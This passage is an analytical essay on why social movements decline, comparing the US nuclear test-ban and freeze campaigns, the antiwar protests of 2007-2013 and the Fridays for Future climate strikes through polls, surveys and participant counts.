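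Nearly all the people in these experiments also decided alone what to do. The megastudy's participants read that climate action leads to friendships, but those who hadn't experienced this could only imagine it. Members of a local group can make real friends there, which gives them a reason to come back even when there is no alarming news.

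## Why nuclear protest faded after 1963 and after 1983

The American campaign against nuclear testing had local groups, experienced leaders and a frightened public, yet it declined soon after its greatest success. A much larger campaign for a freeze on nuclear weapons drew crowds to the streets in the early 1980s but had disappeared from public view by the end of the decade. The United States kept building nuclear weapons after both campaigns faded. One explanation is that people felt safer. Another is that they were still afraid but thought governments were dealing with the problem again, so protest seemed less necessary.

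### The test ban and the quiet that followed

In the early 1960s Americans had constant reminders of nuclear war. President John F. Kennedy went on television in 1961 to urge a national shelter program, and after many panicky requests his administration distributed 35 million copies of a civil defense booklet. The Cuban missile crisis of October 1962 then made war seem days away. Fallout from weapons tests gave people a more immediate reason to worry.

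The most important test ban organization was the National Committee for a Sane Nuclear Policy, or SANE. It relied on famous sponsors, newspaper advertisements and contacts in Washington. According to Boyer, it also drew thousands of people to a rally in New York's Madison Square Garden in May 1960, and 5,000 of them then marched to the United Nations. The Student Peace Union attracted hundreds of delegates to its national conventions. Women Strike for Peace, which began in 1961, soon brought out 50,000 women in sixty cities.

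In the summer of 1963 the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union signed the Partial Test Ban Treaty, which ended their atmospheric tests but allowed underground ones. The Senate approved it overwhelmingly on September 24. Most commentators welcomed it as the first step toward removing the nuclear danger.

The campaign collapsed within months. Only 25 delegates came to the Student Peace Union's convention in the spring of 1964, and the organization disbanded. Magazines published far fewer articles about nuclear weapons. The share of Americans naming war as the most urgent problem fell from 64 to 16 percent in this period, although Boyer cites more than one collection of polls for the drop, so the wording of the question may have changed. In a 1969 Gallup poll that let people name two or three problems, only 2 percent mentioned the danger of nuclear war.

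Weapons development continued after the treaty, and some of the later tests involved weapons fifty times as powerful as the Hiroshima bomb. The United States also tested more often than in the five years before, but that baseline is low. The historian Lawrence Wittner explained in a talk published by Peace Magazine that the nuclear powers had observed a voluntary moratorium for about three years from 1958. The comparison therefore shows that the treaty failed to stop testing, but not that it led to more. Better evidence of a continuing arms race is that by the early 1970s the United States was fitting missiles with several warheads, up to sixteen on some, each of which could hit a separate target.

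The decline came later abroad. Wittner's *The Nuclear Threat Ignored* (1998) puts attendance at the antinuclear marches of Easter 1962 at about 200,000 people in thirteen countries. In 1964, after the treaty, half a million marched in twenty countries. The average per country rose from roughly 15,000 to 25,000, so the growth did not come only from new countries joining. Relief at the treaty can't have ended the protests everywhere at once. Britain had its own bomb, and marchers there may have felt that a test ban did not address their main complaint. Within a few more years, the British campaign had nearly vanished too.

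### Safer, or just less visible?

Boyer first considers two popular explanations. The psychiatrist Robert Jay Lifton argued that people deaden their feelings about a threat too terrible to face, which he called "psychic numbing". Others blamed the Pentagon and the arms industry for lulling the public. Boyer thinks both had some influence, but both were also present when protest was strong, so neither explains why concern fell when it did. Explaining the timing is a good test, and Boyer's own five reasons don't all meet it equally well.

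The first explanation is that people thought the risk had fallen. The test ban seemed to start a series of agreements, and by 1975, 106 nations had signed it. In 1972 the first Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT I) produced limits on missile launchers and missile defenses. SALT I did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, and a former adviser to the US arms control agency dismissed such diplomacy as "cosmetics", but it could still reassure people who did not want to study the details. The timing also fits, since the test ban came just before the protest collapsed.

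Boyer's second reason is that the danger came to feel less immediate. Tests went underground, the government played down civil defense, and memories of Hiroshima faded. Writers and filmmakers produced much less about nuclear war. Even the vocabulary was soothing or obscure, with missiles called Minuteman and Hound Dog and a long list of acronyms.

The threat of nuclear war can lose immediacy without people feeling safer. A person may tell a pollster that nuclear war is as likely as before, yet hardly think about it for the rest of the year. The 1965 blackout, which many people took for the start of a nuclear war, suggests that the fear was still there and needed only a trigger. The 1963 treaty had banned the part of the arms race that people could see and left the rest in place, as a partial cap on AI development might do.

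Reminders could bring the fear back, at least briefly. In 1970 two sociologists at the University of Missouri showed students a documentary about the victims of Hiroshima and Nagasaki, and immediately afterward the students were more opposed to nuclear war. Boyer doubts that the effect lasted, and compares the students to drivers who slow down after passing a bad accident but soon speed up again.

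### The peaceful atom and the experts

The third reason is the promise of civilian nuclear energy. Glenn Seaborg, who headed the Atomic Energy Commission through the 1960s, predicted cheap power, medical wonders and abundant crops, and by 1973 the country had 37 nuclear power plants. Boyer argues that these hopeful images offset the frightening ones.

This is the weakest of the five explanations. Most of the evidence consists of speeches and articles by people promoting nuclear power, which show what the public heard but not what it believed. The program also gained momentum only in the mid-1960s, after the campaign had begun to collapse, so at most it helped keep protest from returning. In the late 1970s, according to Wittner, contamination from nuclear power plants helped revive nuclear fears.

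The fourth reason is that nuclear strategy became hard for ordinary citizens to argue with. By the 1960s, specialists at research institutes such as the RAND Corporation were using game theory and computer simulations to plan for nuclear war. This would reduce efficacy, because people who don't feel qualified to judge a policy have little reason to think they can change it.

The theory the specialists produced was also reassuring. Under deterrence, each side keeps enough weapons to destroy the other even after suffering a surprise attack, so neither has a reason to strike first. A huge arsenal then looks like a source of safety, and the arms race should end in a stable tie. But in 1965 the Second Vatican Council condemned any act of war aimed at destroying whole cities, which was what the theory required each side to threaten.

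Strategists had worked out the main ideas of deterrence theory by the 1950s, but Boyer dates their heavy public promotion to the later 1960s, after protest had begun to fade. Like the peaceful atom, deterrence theory is therefore a better explanation for why protest stayed low than for why it declined.

### Vietnam, the New Left and exhaustion

Boyer's fifth reason is that activists found other causes. At SANE's board meeting in July 1966, disarmament, nuclear tests and the spread of nuclear weapons were together item 9 on a long agenda, and the rest of the agenda covered Vietnam and related matters. The board agreed that Vietnam had to come first until the war ended. The organization split in 1967 over how closely to work with radical opponents of the war, and in 1969 it dropped "Nuclear" from its name. In the 1969 Gallup poll, 63 percent of Americans named Vietnam as one of the country's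 main problems.

Many younger activists had already broken with SANE. In 1960, after a senator accused SANE of harboring communists, it barred them from membership, and its student branch left in protest. Some of the students who then campaigned independently against the bomb later joined Students for a Democratic Society (SDS), the leading campus organization of the New Left. SDS sent organizers into poor neighborhoods, where they found that residents cared more about garbage collection than about the arms race.

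SDS also neglected nuclear weapons because it trusted the government to avoid nuclear war, though it distrusted the government on almost everything else. In its 1963 manifesto, which appeared soon after the test ban was announced, SDS assumed that the country's leaders understood how irrational a nuclear war would be and would find ways to avoid one. These activists thought the same leaders would happily fight smaller wars to protect American business.

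Wittner lists fewer reasons for the decline than Boyer. They include the belief that the nuclear crisis was over, exhaustion after a decade of campaigning, and the pull of Vietnam and other causes.

Some of SANE's veterans must have been exhausted, but that doesn't explain why others failed to replace them. A student organization loses members to graduation every year and survives only by recruiting. The Student Peace Union was just five years old when it folded in 1964, so a shortage of new members is a more likely cause than exhaustion among existing ones.

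The Vietnam War drew people and attention away from the nuclear issue, but its timing doesn't closely match the decline or revival of nuclear protest. The major American escalation came in February 1965, almost a year after the Student Peace Union's last convention, and Eugene Rabinowitch, who edited the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, had noticed the change of mood by January 1964. The war may still have had some influence from the start, since a student group at the University of Wisconsin switched from disarmament to Vietnam as early as the fall of 1963. The last great wave of antiwar demonstrations came in May 1970, yet nuclear protest did not recover until the end of the decade. If Vietnam had been the main obstacle, nuclear protest would probably have revived several years earlier. Détente, the improvement in relations with the Soviet Union, better explains why there was so little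 nuclear protest in the early 1970s.

### How far the relief was justified

Boyer first writes that complacency had little objective basis, then concedes that détente made it rational to be somewhat less afraid. These claims are hard to reconcile unless we distinguish how bad a war would be from how likely it was.

Nobody knows whether people were right to worry less about nuclear war after 1963, because larger arsenals could have made a war more destructive even as it became less likely. Suppose the yearly chance of war fell by half while a war became 25 percent more destructive. The expected harm would be 0.5 × 1.25, or about 63 percent of its earlier level, and people would have been right to worry less. If the chance had fallen by only a tenth, the expected harm would have risen to about 113 percent of its earlier level, and the relief would have been a mistake.

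Détente made a deliberate attack less likely, but it did less to prevent false alarms caused by the technical failures and human error that activists of the 1950s had also feared. Such accidents could presumably happen in more ways as weapons became more numerous and complex. The public therefore seems to have been right that the risk of war was falling in the mid-1960s, but to have had little reason to nearly forget the subject.

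### The rise of the nuclear freeze

Nuclear protest returned when relations between the superpowers broke down. The Nation's *Remembering June 12* (2007) notes that the freeze campaign began under President Jimmy Carter, who responded to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan by threatening to use nuclear weapons if Soviet forces moved on the Persian Gulf. SALT II, a second arms limitation treaty, had also failed to win ratification.

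In April 1980 Randall Forsberg, a defense researcher, and several peace groups called on both superpowers to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. The demand was simple, and because it applied equally to both sides, opponents had trouble dismissing it as pro-Soviet. That November, voters in western Massachusetts approved it in 59 of the 62 towns where it was on the ballot.

The nuclear freeze campaign grew enormously after Ronald Reagan became president in 1981. Officials talked about fighting and winning a nuclear war, and ordered cities to plan for mass evacuations. *Nuclear Anxieties, Then and Now* (Cortright 2022), a review of a history of the freeze, cites a Gallup poll from that September in which 70 percent of Americans considered nuclear war a real possibility and 30 percent thought the chances were "good" or "certain".

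On June 12, 1982, about a million people marched in New York, then the largest political demonstration in American history. Wittner reports in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that more than 2.3 million Americans signed the nuclear freeze campaign's petitions. That fall, voters approved freeze referendums in nine of the ten states that held them. Together, the state and local referendums covered about a third of the national electorate.

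Reagan's government responded with both attacks and concessions. Reagan claimed that foreign agents had helped start the campaign, but in April 1982 he also began saying that nobody could win a nuclear war and that it must never happen. In March 1983 he proposed a missile defense to make nuclear weapons obsolete. In January 1984 he called for peace with the Soviet Union and a world without nuclear weapons. Serious negotiations followed after Mikhail Gorbachev took power in March 1985, and a 1987 treaty removed all intermediate-range nuclear missiles from Europe.

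### What declined after 1983

The freeze began to decline well before that treaty. In the fall of 1983 an estimated five million people worldwide took part in antinuclear demonstrations, mostly against new American missiles bound for Western Europe. The first missiles arrived late that year anyway. American media coverage of the freeze fell rapidly after 1983. Meyer notes that the movement shrank as Reagan softened his language, even though military spending was still rising. This is unusual, because peace movements have historically grown when military spending increased.

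Public support for a freeze held steady even as coverage collapsed. Five polls in 1983 found an average of 72 percent in favor, almost the same as the year before. Support for higher military spending fell from 61 percent in 1981 to 16 percent in 1985, though some of the drop may have come from people who thought Reagan had already spent enough.

Cortright, who directed SANE at the time, argues that historians exaggerate the decline. The freeze campaign lost momentum after Reagan's landslide reelection in 1984, but membership of SANE and other groups kept rising. Their lobbying helped cut the planned number of MX missiles, a new long-range weapon, from 200 to 50. Cortright had an interest in SANE's reputation and gives no membership figures, but the claim is plausible. *Peace Protest and Policy*, a 1993 article by Meyer, used mass media sources to identify periods of mobilization, a method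 that would miss a movement whose members had switched from marching to lobbying.

The number of peace groups was falling by the second half of the 1980s. Colwell and Bond (1994), in *American Peace Movement Organizations*, used a national directory that listed 8,800 groups in 1986 and 7,700 in 1987, a drop of about 12 percent. The freeze campaign merged with SANE in 1987. Street protest probably shrank first, and the organizational base followed a few years later.

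### Peace groups after the Cold War

The end of the Cold War brought a deeper decline. In 1988 researchers surveyed every group in the directory that had reported a budget of at least $30,000 and a random sample of the rest. More than 400 groups replied. When the researchers wrote to those groups again in 1992, almost 250 replied. Some of the others may have ignored the questionnaire rather than closed.

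| Typical (median) group | 1988 | 1992 |
|---|---|---|
| Larger groups: members | 1,500 | 1,000 |
| Larger groups: yearly spending | $85,000 | $110,700 |
| Smaller groups: members | 63 | 45 |
| Smaller groups: yearly spending | $6,250 | $2,800 |

The typical larger group had a third fewer members in 1992 but was spending 30 percent more. That may be partly because the poorest groups had disappeared from the sample. It also suggests that a group can keep its office and payroll after losing many of its members. Small groups lacked this protection, and their typical budget fell by more than half. Bob Edwards and Sam Marullo, who worked on the 1992 survey, studied the loss of these organizations in a 1995 article, *Organizational Mortality in a Declining Social Movement*.

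Many of the surviving groups changed their priorities. The share of larger groups that made verifiable arms control with Moscow a major goal fell from 42 to 22 percent, while the share working for social justice rose from 55 to 71 percent and the share working to protect the environment nearly doubled to 40 percent. Marullo (1996), in *Frame Changes and Social Movement Contraction*, also found that the groups' overall emphasis shifted as the movement contracted. But about half of the larger groups still aimed to eliminate nuclear weapons worldwide, roughly as many as in 1988. They still saw the weapons as a danger, but getting two hostile superpowers to negotiate had become less pressing.

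The surviving groups reported that the 1991 Gulf War had affected them more than the upheaval in the Soviet bloc. Colwell and Bond could not ask the groups that had closed, which the end of the Cold War may have affected most. Even so, the responses suggest that a new war could still rouse peace groups as the Cold War threat receded.

### Two mechanisms of decline

Meyer's explanation is about who seems to be handling the danger, rather than how much danger people perceive, and it starts with the experts. Specialists who favor restraint have little reason to involve the public as long as they believe officials are listening to them. When they start losing the argument inside government, they look for allies outside it, and they bring knowledge and prestige to the activists who were campaigning all along.

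A government can reverse this by returning to negotiations. The experts go back to advising officials. Once officials have banned the tests that cause fallout, the movement also loses the simple demand that held its coalition together. "End nuclear testing" appeals to pacifists, parents and physicists, but after a ban they must agree on what to ask for next, and many of them will want different things.

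Meyer (1993), in *Institutionalizing Dissent*, argues that American institutions are especially good at absorbing protest because they divide power among so many bodies. Challengers can easily find somewhere to take part, and a movement breaks up as its members pursue different routes. Congress absorbed the freeze campaign this way, perhaps without meaning to. The campaign had planned to spend several years building local support before seeking legislation. Sympathetic members of Congress, the kind of powerful allies that opportunity theorists usually count as a help, took control of that timetable by introducing resolutions early. Amendments then muddled the text, and the version the House passed in May 1983 was nonbinding and did nothing to slow the arms buildup.

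The two mechanisms can also operate together, because trusting officials gives people a reason to feel safe. The SDS manifesto, for example, neglected the nuclear issue because its writers expected the government to prevent a nuclear war. That expectation was both a judgment about institutions and a low estimate of the danger. The two explanations can be told apart only when people stop protesting while still worried.

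| Evidence | People felt safer | Institutions seemed able to manage |
|---|---|---|
| The Student Peace Union folded months after the test ban | Fits | Fits |
| Protest revived when arms control broke down around 1980 | Fits, since fear was high | Fits |
| Most Americans still worried about nuclear war in 1985 | Fits poorly | Fits |
| SANE's membership kept rising after 1984 | Fits poorly | Fits, if members turned to lobbying |
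| The freeze faded before serious talks resumed | Unclear | Fits poorly |
| Peace groups shrank after the Cold War | Fits | Fits |

The best evidence on worry comes from Powell (2023), *Nuclear Autumn, Nuclear Winter*, which gathers American polls from the 1980s. One question, repeated seven times in identical words, asked how much people personally worried about nuclear war. In June 1983, 51 percent said "a lot". By December, after a Soviet fighter had shot down a Korean airliner and 100 million people had watched a television film about a nuclear attack, 60 percent did. In November 1985, long after the great marches had ended, nearly eight in ten people still worried at least a little. The series begins a year after the New York march, so it doesn't show whether worry was even higher in 1982.

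Belief that a nuclear war was likely declined slowly. In Powell's averages of survey questions, it peaked at about 40 percent in 1982, was only a point or two lower in 1983, and fell to about 23 percent by 1991. The questions differed in wording and in the periods they covered, so small changes mean little. The long decline may help explain why groups kept losing members in the late 1980s, but a change of a point or two can hardly explain why protest receded so soon after June 1982.

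A fall in that belief might not discourage activism anyway. Powell cites a study by Greg Diamond and Jerald Bachman of American high school seniors between 1975 and 1984. Students who often worried about nuclear war were more inclined than others to take part in politics, but those who thought annihilation was likely were less inclined to. They were also more likely to feel worthless and cut off from their communities. If adults were similar, the movement's most likely recruits were people who often worried about nuclear war, and there were still plenty of them in 1985.

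More fear doesn't reliably help a peace movement, because people can fear the enemy more than the weapons and respond to a crisis by demanding more missiles. Meyer notes that the first postwar campaign against the bomb, in the late 1940s, faded when fear of the Soviet Union overtook fear of nuclear war. Boyer reports that public opposition to testing in the 1950s weakened when tension with Moscow rose, and grew when it eased.

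Meyer's explanation fits the freeze better than the idea that people simply felt safer, but it has trouble with the timing. The new missiles went into Europe in late 1983, and for more than a year afterward the Soviet government resisted Reagan's efforts to restart negotiations. The movement was already losing ground, even though institutions were hardly managing the problem. Meyer's explanation requires only that institutions appear capable of managing it, and Reagan's speeches may have created that appearance. But eight weeks before a million people marched in New York in 1982, Reagan had already started to say that nobody could win a nuclear war. The theory needs to explain why such reassurance would have worked in 1984 but not in 1982.

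Some people may instead have given up. Millions had marched against the missiles, which were still deployed on schedule, and American voters then reelected Reagan by a landslide. People who were still frightened could reasonably have concluded that protest didn't work. Powell similarly suggests that many Americans put nuclear war out of their minds because they saw little they could do about it. In a 1982 poll, 49 percent said they were concerned but tried not to think about it, while 19 percent said they worried about it frequently. But the great march took place that same year, so avoidance alone can't explain the later decline. A better test would need polls that asked the same people each year whether they thought protest could change nuclear policy.

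The evidence for 1963 is thinner because the polls in Boyer's account measure attention, not how likely people thought a nuclear war was or whether they trusted the government to prevent one. Still, the nuclear issue nearly vanished from lists of the country's main problems after the test ban. In the polls Powell collected, by contrast, it came closest to matching the economy as the top national concern in 1985, well after the freeze had peaked. Feeling safer, or at least thinking about the danger less, therefore probably did more to weaken protest in the 1960s than in the 1980s.

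The 1990s fit either explanation. The danger itself very likely fell in that decade, because the superpowers were no longer enemies and both made large cuts to their arsenals.

Since then the experts' assessment has become much worse, but no comparable movement has emerged. In June 2026 Meyer marked the anniversary of the New York march with a post on the blog Politics Outdoors, *Froze and reversed the arms race*. The Doomsday Clock had stood at four minutes to midnight in 1981, when the freeze was taking off, and it now stood at 85 seconds, the closest ever. Meyer also described arms control negotiations as largely stalled, which should encourage protest if people take to the streets when institutions fail. Yet Meyer asked readers whether they had even heard of the clock, and observed that it no longer seemed to get much public attention.

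## Movements that shrank while the danger remained

Détente and the end of the Cold War probably made war less likely, so the nuclear cases can't show whether a movement fades only when the danger does. Two later movements are a clearer test. The American campaign against the wars in Iraq and Afghanistan nearly vanished while one of those wars was growing, and the school strikes for the climate shrank while the planet kept warming.

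### How the antiwar crowds emptied

On January 27, 2007, about 100,000 people rallied in Washington to demand that Congress end the war in Iraq. Democrats had won control of Congress less than three months earlier, helped by public discontent with the war. No antiwar rally over the next three years was as large. By October 2009, the protests were drawing only hundreds of people, according to a Wall Street Journal report quoted by Econlib (2011).

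*The Partisan Dynamics of Contention* (2011), by the political scientist Michael Heaney and the sociologist Fabio Rojas, examines who attended antiwar protests. It draws on interviews with 40 movement leaders and 5,398 surveys of demonstrators at 27 protests between January 2007 and December 2009, mostly in Washington, New York, Chicago and San Francisco. At the height of the protests under President George W. Bush, Democrats made up between 36 and 54 percent of the crowds, according to *How Partisanship Killed the Anti-War Movement*, Reason's review of the researchers' later book. The University of Michigan's announcement of the study, *Did Obama's election kill the antiwar movement?* (2011), reports that the Democrats' share fell from 37 percent in January 2009, when Barack Obama took office, to 19 percent in November. The share of third-party members rose from 16 to 34 percent over the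 same months.

Heaney and Rojas conclude that Democrats had joined the antiwar protests largely out of hostility to Republicans, and left once their party held power. In a passage quoted in ZNetwork's *It's the Blind Partisanship*, they attribute the demobilization to "a party victory" rather than a policy victory.

But the departure of Democrats can't directly account for most of the collapse. Suppose half of a crowd of 100,000 are Democrats. If enough of them leave to bring their share down to 20 percent, and everyone else stays, 62,500 people remain. A crowd of 500 that is also 20 percent Democrats has only 400 other people in it, less than 1 percent of the original 50,000 non-Democrats. Nearly all the non-Democrats must have stopped coming too.

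Heaney and Rojas answer that Democrats held together the movement's broadest coalition, and that after they left, it broke up into smaller, more radical groups that could not draw large crowds. This is plausible, since people are less inclined to join a march they expect to be tiny. But if so, partisanship triggered a wider collapse that also had other causes. In *Social Movements in a Polarized America*, the last chapter of their 2015 book, Heaney and Rojas point to burnout after years of protest and the shortage of money that followed the financial crisis.

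The book finds that the movement's main organizations worked harder to bring people out in 2007 and 2008, when interest among ordinary participants was already falling. By 2010 the leading coalition, United for Peace and Justice, had gone from paid staff and a budget of more than $1 million to volunteers and less than $100,000. Money and staff evidently didn't keep turnout up, although theories of the organizational base might lead one to expect that they would.

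David Swanson, the antiwar activist who wrote the ZNetwork piece, thinks this excuses the leaders too easily. In March 2007 the progressive group MoveOn asked its members whether they supported a Democratic bill that kept funding the war with weak conditions, but did not offer them a rival plan that would have funded only withdrawal. Swanson was on the losing side of that dispute, but the example shows how an organization can appear to follow its members while narrowing their choices.

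### Whether the wars had become less dangerous

The danger in Iraq really had fallen by 2009. Passages from the book reproduced in Bet On It's *Party in the Street and the Party in Their Heads* describe declining violence and the Bush administration's November 2008 agreement to remove all American troops by the end of 2011. Obama had campaigned on leaving twenty months sooner but largely kept to Bush's timetable. People who had marched mainly about Iraq therefore had some reason to worry less, though not because of anything Obama had done.

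The danger in Afghanistan grew after Obama took office. American troop numbers there rose from about 35,000 to a peak of 100,000, far more than he had proposed as a candidate. In his first four years, 1,530 American service members died there, compared with 630 in all eight years under Bush, so the yearly rate was almost five times as high. The antiwar movement mostly stopped protesting, though it would have turned its attention from Iraq to Afghanistan if people protested in proportion to the harm.

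Heaney and Rojas also surveyed demonstrators when Obama proposed missile strikes on Syria in August 2013. The proposal was a new policy threat, yet the protests drew only a few hundred people each. Of the 227 people surveyed, 19 percent were Democrats (Heaney and Rojas 2015, *Epilogue*). The Sierra Club, by contrast, gained members under Obama while fighting the Keystone XL pipeline. The two movements may have differed because the club still had its staff and mailing lists, whereas the antiwar movement had lost much of its organizational base by 2013.

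### Less threat, or more trust?

Whether the Democrats who left felt less threatened or trusted an ally to deal with the threat depends partly on how threat is defined. If threat means the loss people expect when they do nothing, trust in a president lowers it even for someone who thinks the war is as terrible as ever. Suppose a protester in 2006 expected the war to last ten more years if nobody marched, and in 2009 expected the new president to end it in three. The expected loss has fallen by 70 percent, even though the war is no milder.

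Most of the evidence suggests that the departing activists trusted Obama. According to the review in Reason, Heaney and Rojas found that they "continued to dislike the war" but trusted him to do the right thing. Democrats were also more likely than other activists to think that the administration was managing the wars well. Those who kept marching drew the opposite conclusion from the same policies. According to the political science blog Good Authority, the remaining activists had largely turned against Obama by the end of 2009, and the changing mix of participants doesn't fully explain the shift.

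Trust in Obama can't explain the decline in 2007 and 2008, when Bush was still president and was sending more troops to Iraq. Democrats had won control of Congress, but Congress kept funding the war. Heaney and Rojas suggest that the Democrats' growing power may have persuaded many activists that somebody would deal with the war. This resembles Meyer's account of the nuclear freeze, in which protest shrinks once institutions seem able to manage a problem.

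Some Democrats may have seen Bush himself as the threat. In a summary reproduced in First Things' *The Day Democrats Dumped the Antiwar Movement* (2010), Rojas wrote that Democrats had used the peace movement to express their feelings about the president. If so, the election removed the policy threat that mattered most to them, which was separate from the deaths in Afghanistan. Grassroots participation in the conservative Tea Party movement also plummeted after Republicans won the House of Representatives in 2010, and a passage of the book quoted by Econlib (2015) attributes both declines to "the removal of a partisan threat". Occupy Wall Street, where only 30 percent of the activists interviewed identified with the Democrats, showed little connection to the electoral calendar.

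This supports the threat position, as long as threat means what people perceive and includes dislike of the other party. It doesn't support the idea that people respond to the size of the actual danger.

The case is more damaging to the opportunity position. After 2006 the movement had new access and powerful allies, two of the openings on Tarrow's list, yet protest fell. Movement leaders also stopped sponsoring lobby days just when Congress was most likely to listen, so activists had not simply switched from marching to lobbying. But Democrats who left were more likely than other activists to take up different issues, above all health care, where a large Democratic majority gave reform its first real chance in fifteen years. Opportunity may therefore have mobilized these people for another cause. A friendly government improves the prospects of many causes at once, and an antiwar group has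 to compete with them for the same volunteers.

### McAdam's puzzle about climate change

Climate change seems to combine a grave danger with unusually weak protest. Polls show that Americans consider it a major problem, yet in 2017 McAdam thought the country still had no effective and lasting grassroots movement about it. In an interview for Stanford News' *Stanford sociologist attempts to explain puzzling lack of grassroots climate change activism*, McAdam gave four main reasons:

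- Opponents had relentlessly denied that climate change was real.
- Gridlock in Congress made action on any issue difficult.
- No part of the population "owned" the issue, in the way that most African Americans identify with the issue of police violence.
- People wrongly believed that the effects were still far off.

The country had more than 400 climate organizations, but most preferred lobbying and public education to disruptive protest. McAdam thought they had achieved virtually nothing in federal policy.

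Gridlock is a lack of political opportunity, and a distant time horizon weakens perceived threat. Ownership of an issue relates more to a movement's organizational base, since a group that already shares an identity is easier to organize. Ownership can't be essential, though, because no particular group owned the issue of nuclear war when a million people marched in 1982. McAdam's puzzle also looks less stark given the huge New York climate march of 2014.

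McAdam expected President Donald Trump's withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement to help the climate movement by giving activists a clear threat to organize around and a way to channel general anger at Trump. His expectation resembles the partisan account of the antiwar movement, and later events partly support it. In Brookings' *How does activism affect the climate debate?* (2024), the sociologist Dana Fisher described the American climate movement under President Joe Biden as "quite demobilized" and said this was very common under Democratic administrations. Fewer people were active than under Trump, though more of them were willing to risk arrest. But 75,000 people joined a march against fossil fuels in New York in September 2023, and the much larger march of 2014 also took place under a Democratic president.

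### From the school strikes to 2026

The movement McAdam had found lacking appeared soon afterward, but its largest crowds were in Europe. The Swedish teenager Greta Thunberg began skipping school to protest in August 2018, and her protest grew into Fridays for Future, a campaign that spread school strikes around the world. About 1.6 million students went on strike on March 15, 2019, according to EcoWatch. *Protest for a future II*, a survey of participants in 19 cities, puts turnout for the week of September 20 to 27 at 7.6 million, at 6,000 events in 185 countries. Perhaps teenagers took ownership of the issue, which McAdam thought no group had done, because they would live with the consequences longest.

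These totals are uncertain. Euronews (2023) cites the movement's own figure of about 3.8 million for 2019, half as many, but adds that the true number was probably higher because organizers may not receive every report.

Germany has the clearest record of what followed. The national counts below come from TerraDaily, for 2019 and 2024, and from Deutschlandfunk's *Klimabewegung Fridays for Future mobilisiert bundesweit Zehntausende* (2026). The Berlin figures come from Ribbeck's *Fridays for Future pre-election climate protest in Berlin attracts far fewer participants* (2025).

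| Date | Place | Participants |
|---|---|---|
| September 2019 | All Germany | 1.4 million |
| September 2024 | All Germany, about 110 towns and cities | more than 75,000 |
| November 2026 | All Germany, about 70 places | tens of thousands |
| 2021, before an election | Berlin | about 20,000 |
| February 2025, before an election | Berlin | 2,000 to 3,000 |

By 2024, strike turnout was about 5 percent of its 2019 level. Counts from organizers and police are rough, and bad weather can reduce turnout in November or February, but these problems could not plausibly explain a fall of that size.

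The danger did not diminish as the crowds shrank. Reports published by the World Meteorological Organization and the United Nations in September 2026 showed that the goal of limiting warming to 1.5°C was out of reach, according to the movement's newsletter article *UN climate report spells disaster* (2026). Tageblatt's *Tausende mit Fridays for Future auf der Straße* (2026) reports that the UN's environment agency expected warming of 2.8°C by the end of the century. The danger was also hard to overlook. *Klimastreik 13.11.2026* (2026), the German Fridays for Future movement's call for the November strike, says that everyone in the country had felt the crisis that summer and that 16,000 people had died.

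Fisher argued in 2024 that mass mobilization was unlikely until people experienced climate disasters themselves. The heat of 2026 was a discouraging early test. Only about 3,000 people came out in Hamburg, fewer than in past years (Böhm, *Klimastreiks in Hamburg und Bremen*, 2026), and protests across Rhineland-Palatinate drew hundreds (Rhein-Zeitung, *Hunderte Teilnehmende bei «Klimastreiks» in Rheinland-Pfalz*, 2026). Vienna's protest in October was larger, with about 10,000 people by the organizers' count (News.at, *"Fridays For Future"-Klimastreik nach Rekordhitze*, 2026). Fisher treated personal experience as necessary but not sufficient, so the German figures don't refute the argument, but they suggest that a deadly summer is not enough to bring back the crowds of 2019.

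### Explanations for the climate decline

Turnout at Fridays for Future had begun to fall before the pandemic, according to an essay in Social Europe, when school strikes stopped seeming subversive and lost their news value. The pandemic is still the most obvious explanation for the decline, because it suddenly stopped the large weekly gatherings the movement depended on. Online demonstrations and art projects never worked as well, the essay says. But the pandemic doesn't explain why so few people came back unless it did lasting damage. Schools replace their students every few years, so a campaign that couldn't meet may have lost the older students who would have recruited the younger ones.

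Other worries also competed for attention. Goethe-Institut's *The German Environmental Movement in Transition* cites a study for Germany's environment agency that found the war in Ukraine and rising energy and living costs had overshadowed climate protection. This resembles Boyer's account of how the Vietnam War drew attention away from nuclear weapons. This explanation fits the years from 2022 well, but not a decline that had started by early 2020.

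New laws could have reassured some people and alarmed others. Germany adopted a national climate law in 2019, which may have persuaded some strikers that the government was finally acting. Later, the government's plan to phase out oil and gas boilers made climate policy itself a threat to homeowners who feared the bill for a new heating system. The plan provoked a bitter dispute, which the Goethe-Institut lists among the possible reasons for falling public support.

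Repression probably explains little of the fall in turnout. Courts in Britain and Germany have jailed activists who blocked roads, which must deter some people from joining such actions. But the events that lost the most people were school strikes and permitted marches, which carried no comparable risk. Goethe-Institut suggests that the road blockers of the German group Last Generation may have lost the wider movement some public support.

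Some former strikers turned to other causes. Europavox Campus' *Fridays For Future, from Hope to Absence* (2025) describes two young women drawn in by the early marches. One now volunteers for the charity Caritas and the other cooks in a solidarity kitchen in Berlin. The movement also changed course, backing a strike by public transport workers in 2024 instead of holding school strikes, according to DW's *Fridays for Future in Germany has a new strategy* (2024). A count of school strikers would miss this activity.

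Lost efficacy is harder to measure but may matter a lot. Fisher points out that even if activists got everything they asked for, the climate would keep getting worse for years, so they would never feel that they had won. A campaign built around 1.5°C also loses its goal once scientists say the target can no longer be met. The newsletter responded by urging readers to fight for "every fraction of a degree", which is sound advice but gives people no clear point at which they will have succeeded.

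The partisan account fits Germany less well than the United States. The Greens joined the national government in December 2021, which might have reassured climate activists as Obama's election reassured antiwar Democrats. By 2026 the Greens were back in opposition and the Hamburg demonstrators were angry at the conservative chancellor, Friedrich Merz, but turnout stayed low. PsyPost's *Study finds partisan hostility drives protest participation in the United States* notes that the link between hostility and protest may differ in countries with several parties, and Germany seems to be an example.

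German climate protest therefore fits neither position well. Turnout stayed far below its peak as the threat became more visible, contrary to what the threat position predicts. It was also low whether or not the Greens were in government, so access to power seems to have made little difference. Protesters had lost the weekly routine and, perhaps, the expectation that marching would work.

### Who stays active

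Turnout figures can't show why some activists stay and others leave. Castiglione, Waltzer and colleagues (2026), in *Why do climate activists stay and why do they leave?*, interviewed 35 young climate activists in California in 2022. Eighteen were still going to meetings, and 17 had been inactive for at least three months. The researchers asked both groups what had kept them involved and what had made staying involved difficult, and recorded which themes each person raised.

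| Theme | Stayed (of 18) | Left (of 17) |
|---|---|---|
| **Reasons for staying involved** | | |
| Sense of community | 17 | 16 |
| Fear or anxiety about the climate | 6 | 12 |
| Anger at injustice | 9 | 3 |
| Hope of reaching goals | 8 | 3 |
| Training or mentoring from other members | 10 | 2 |
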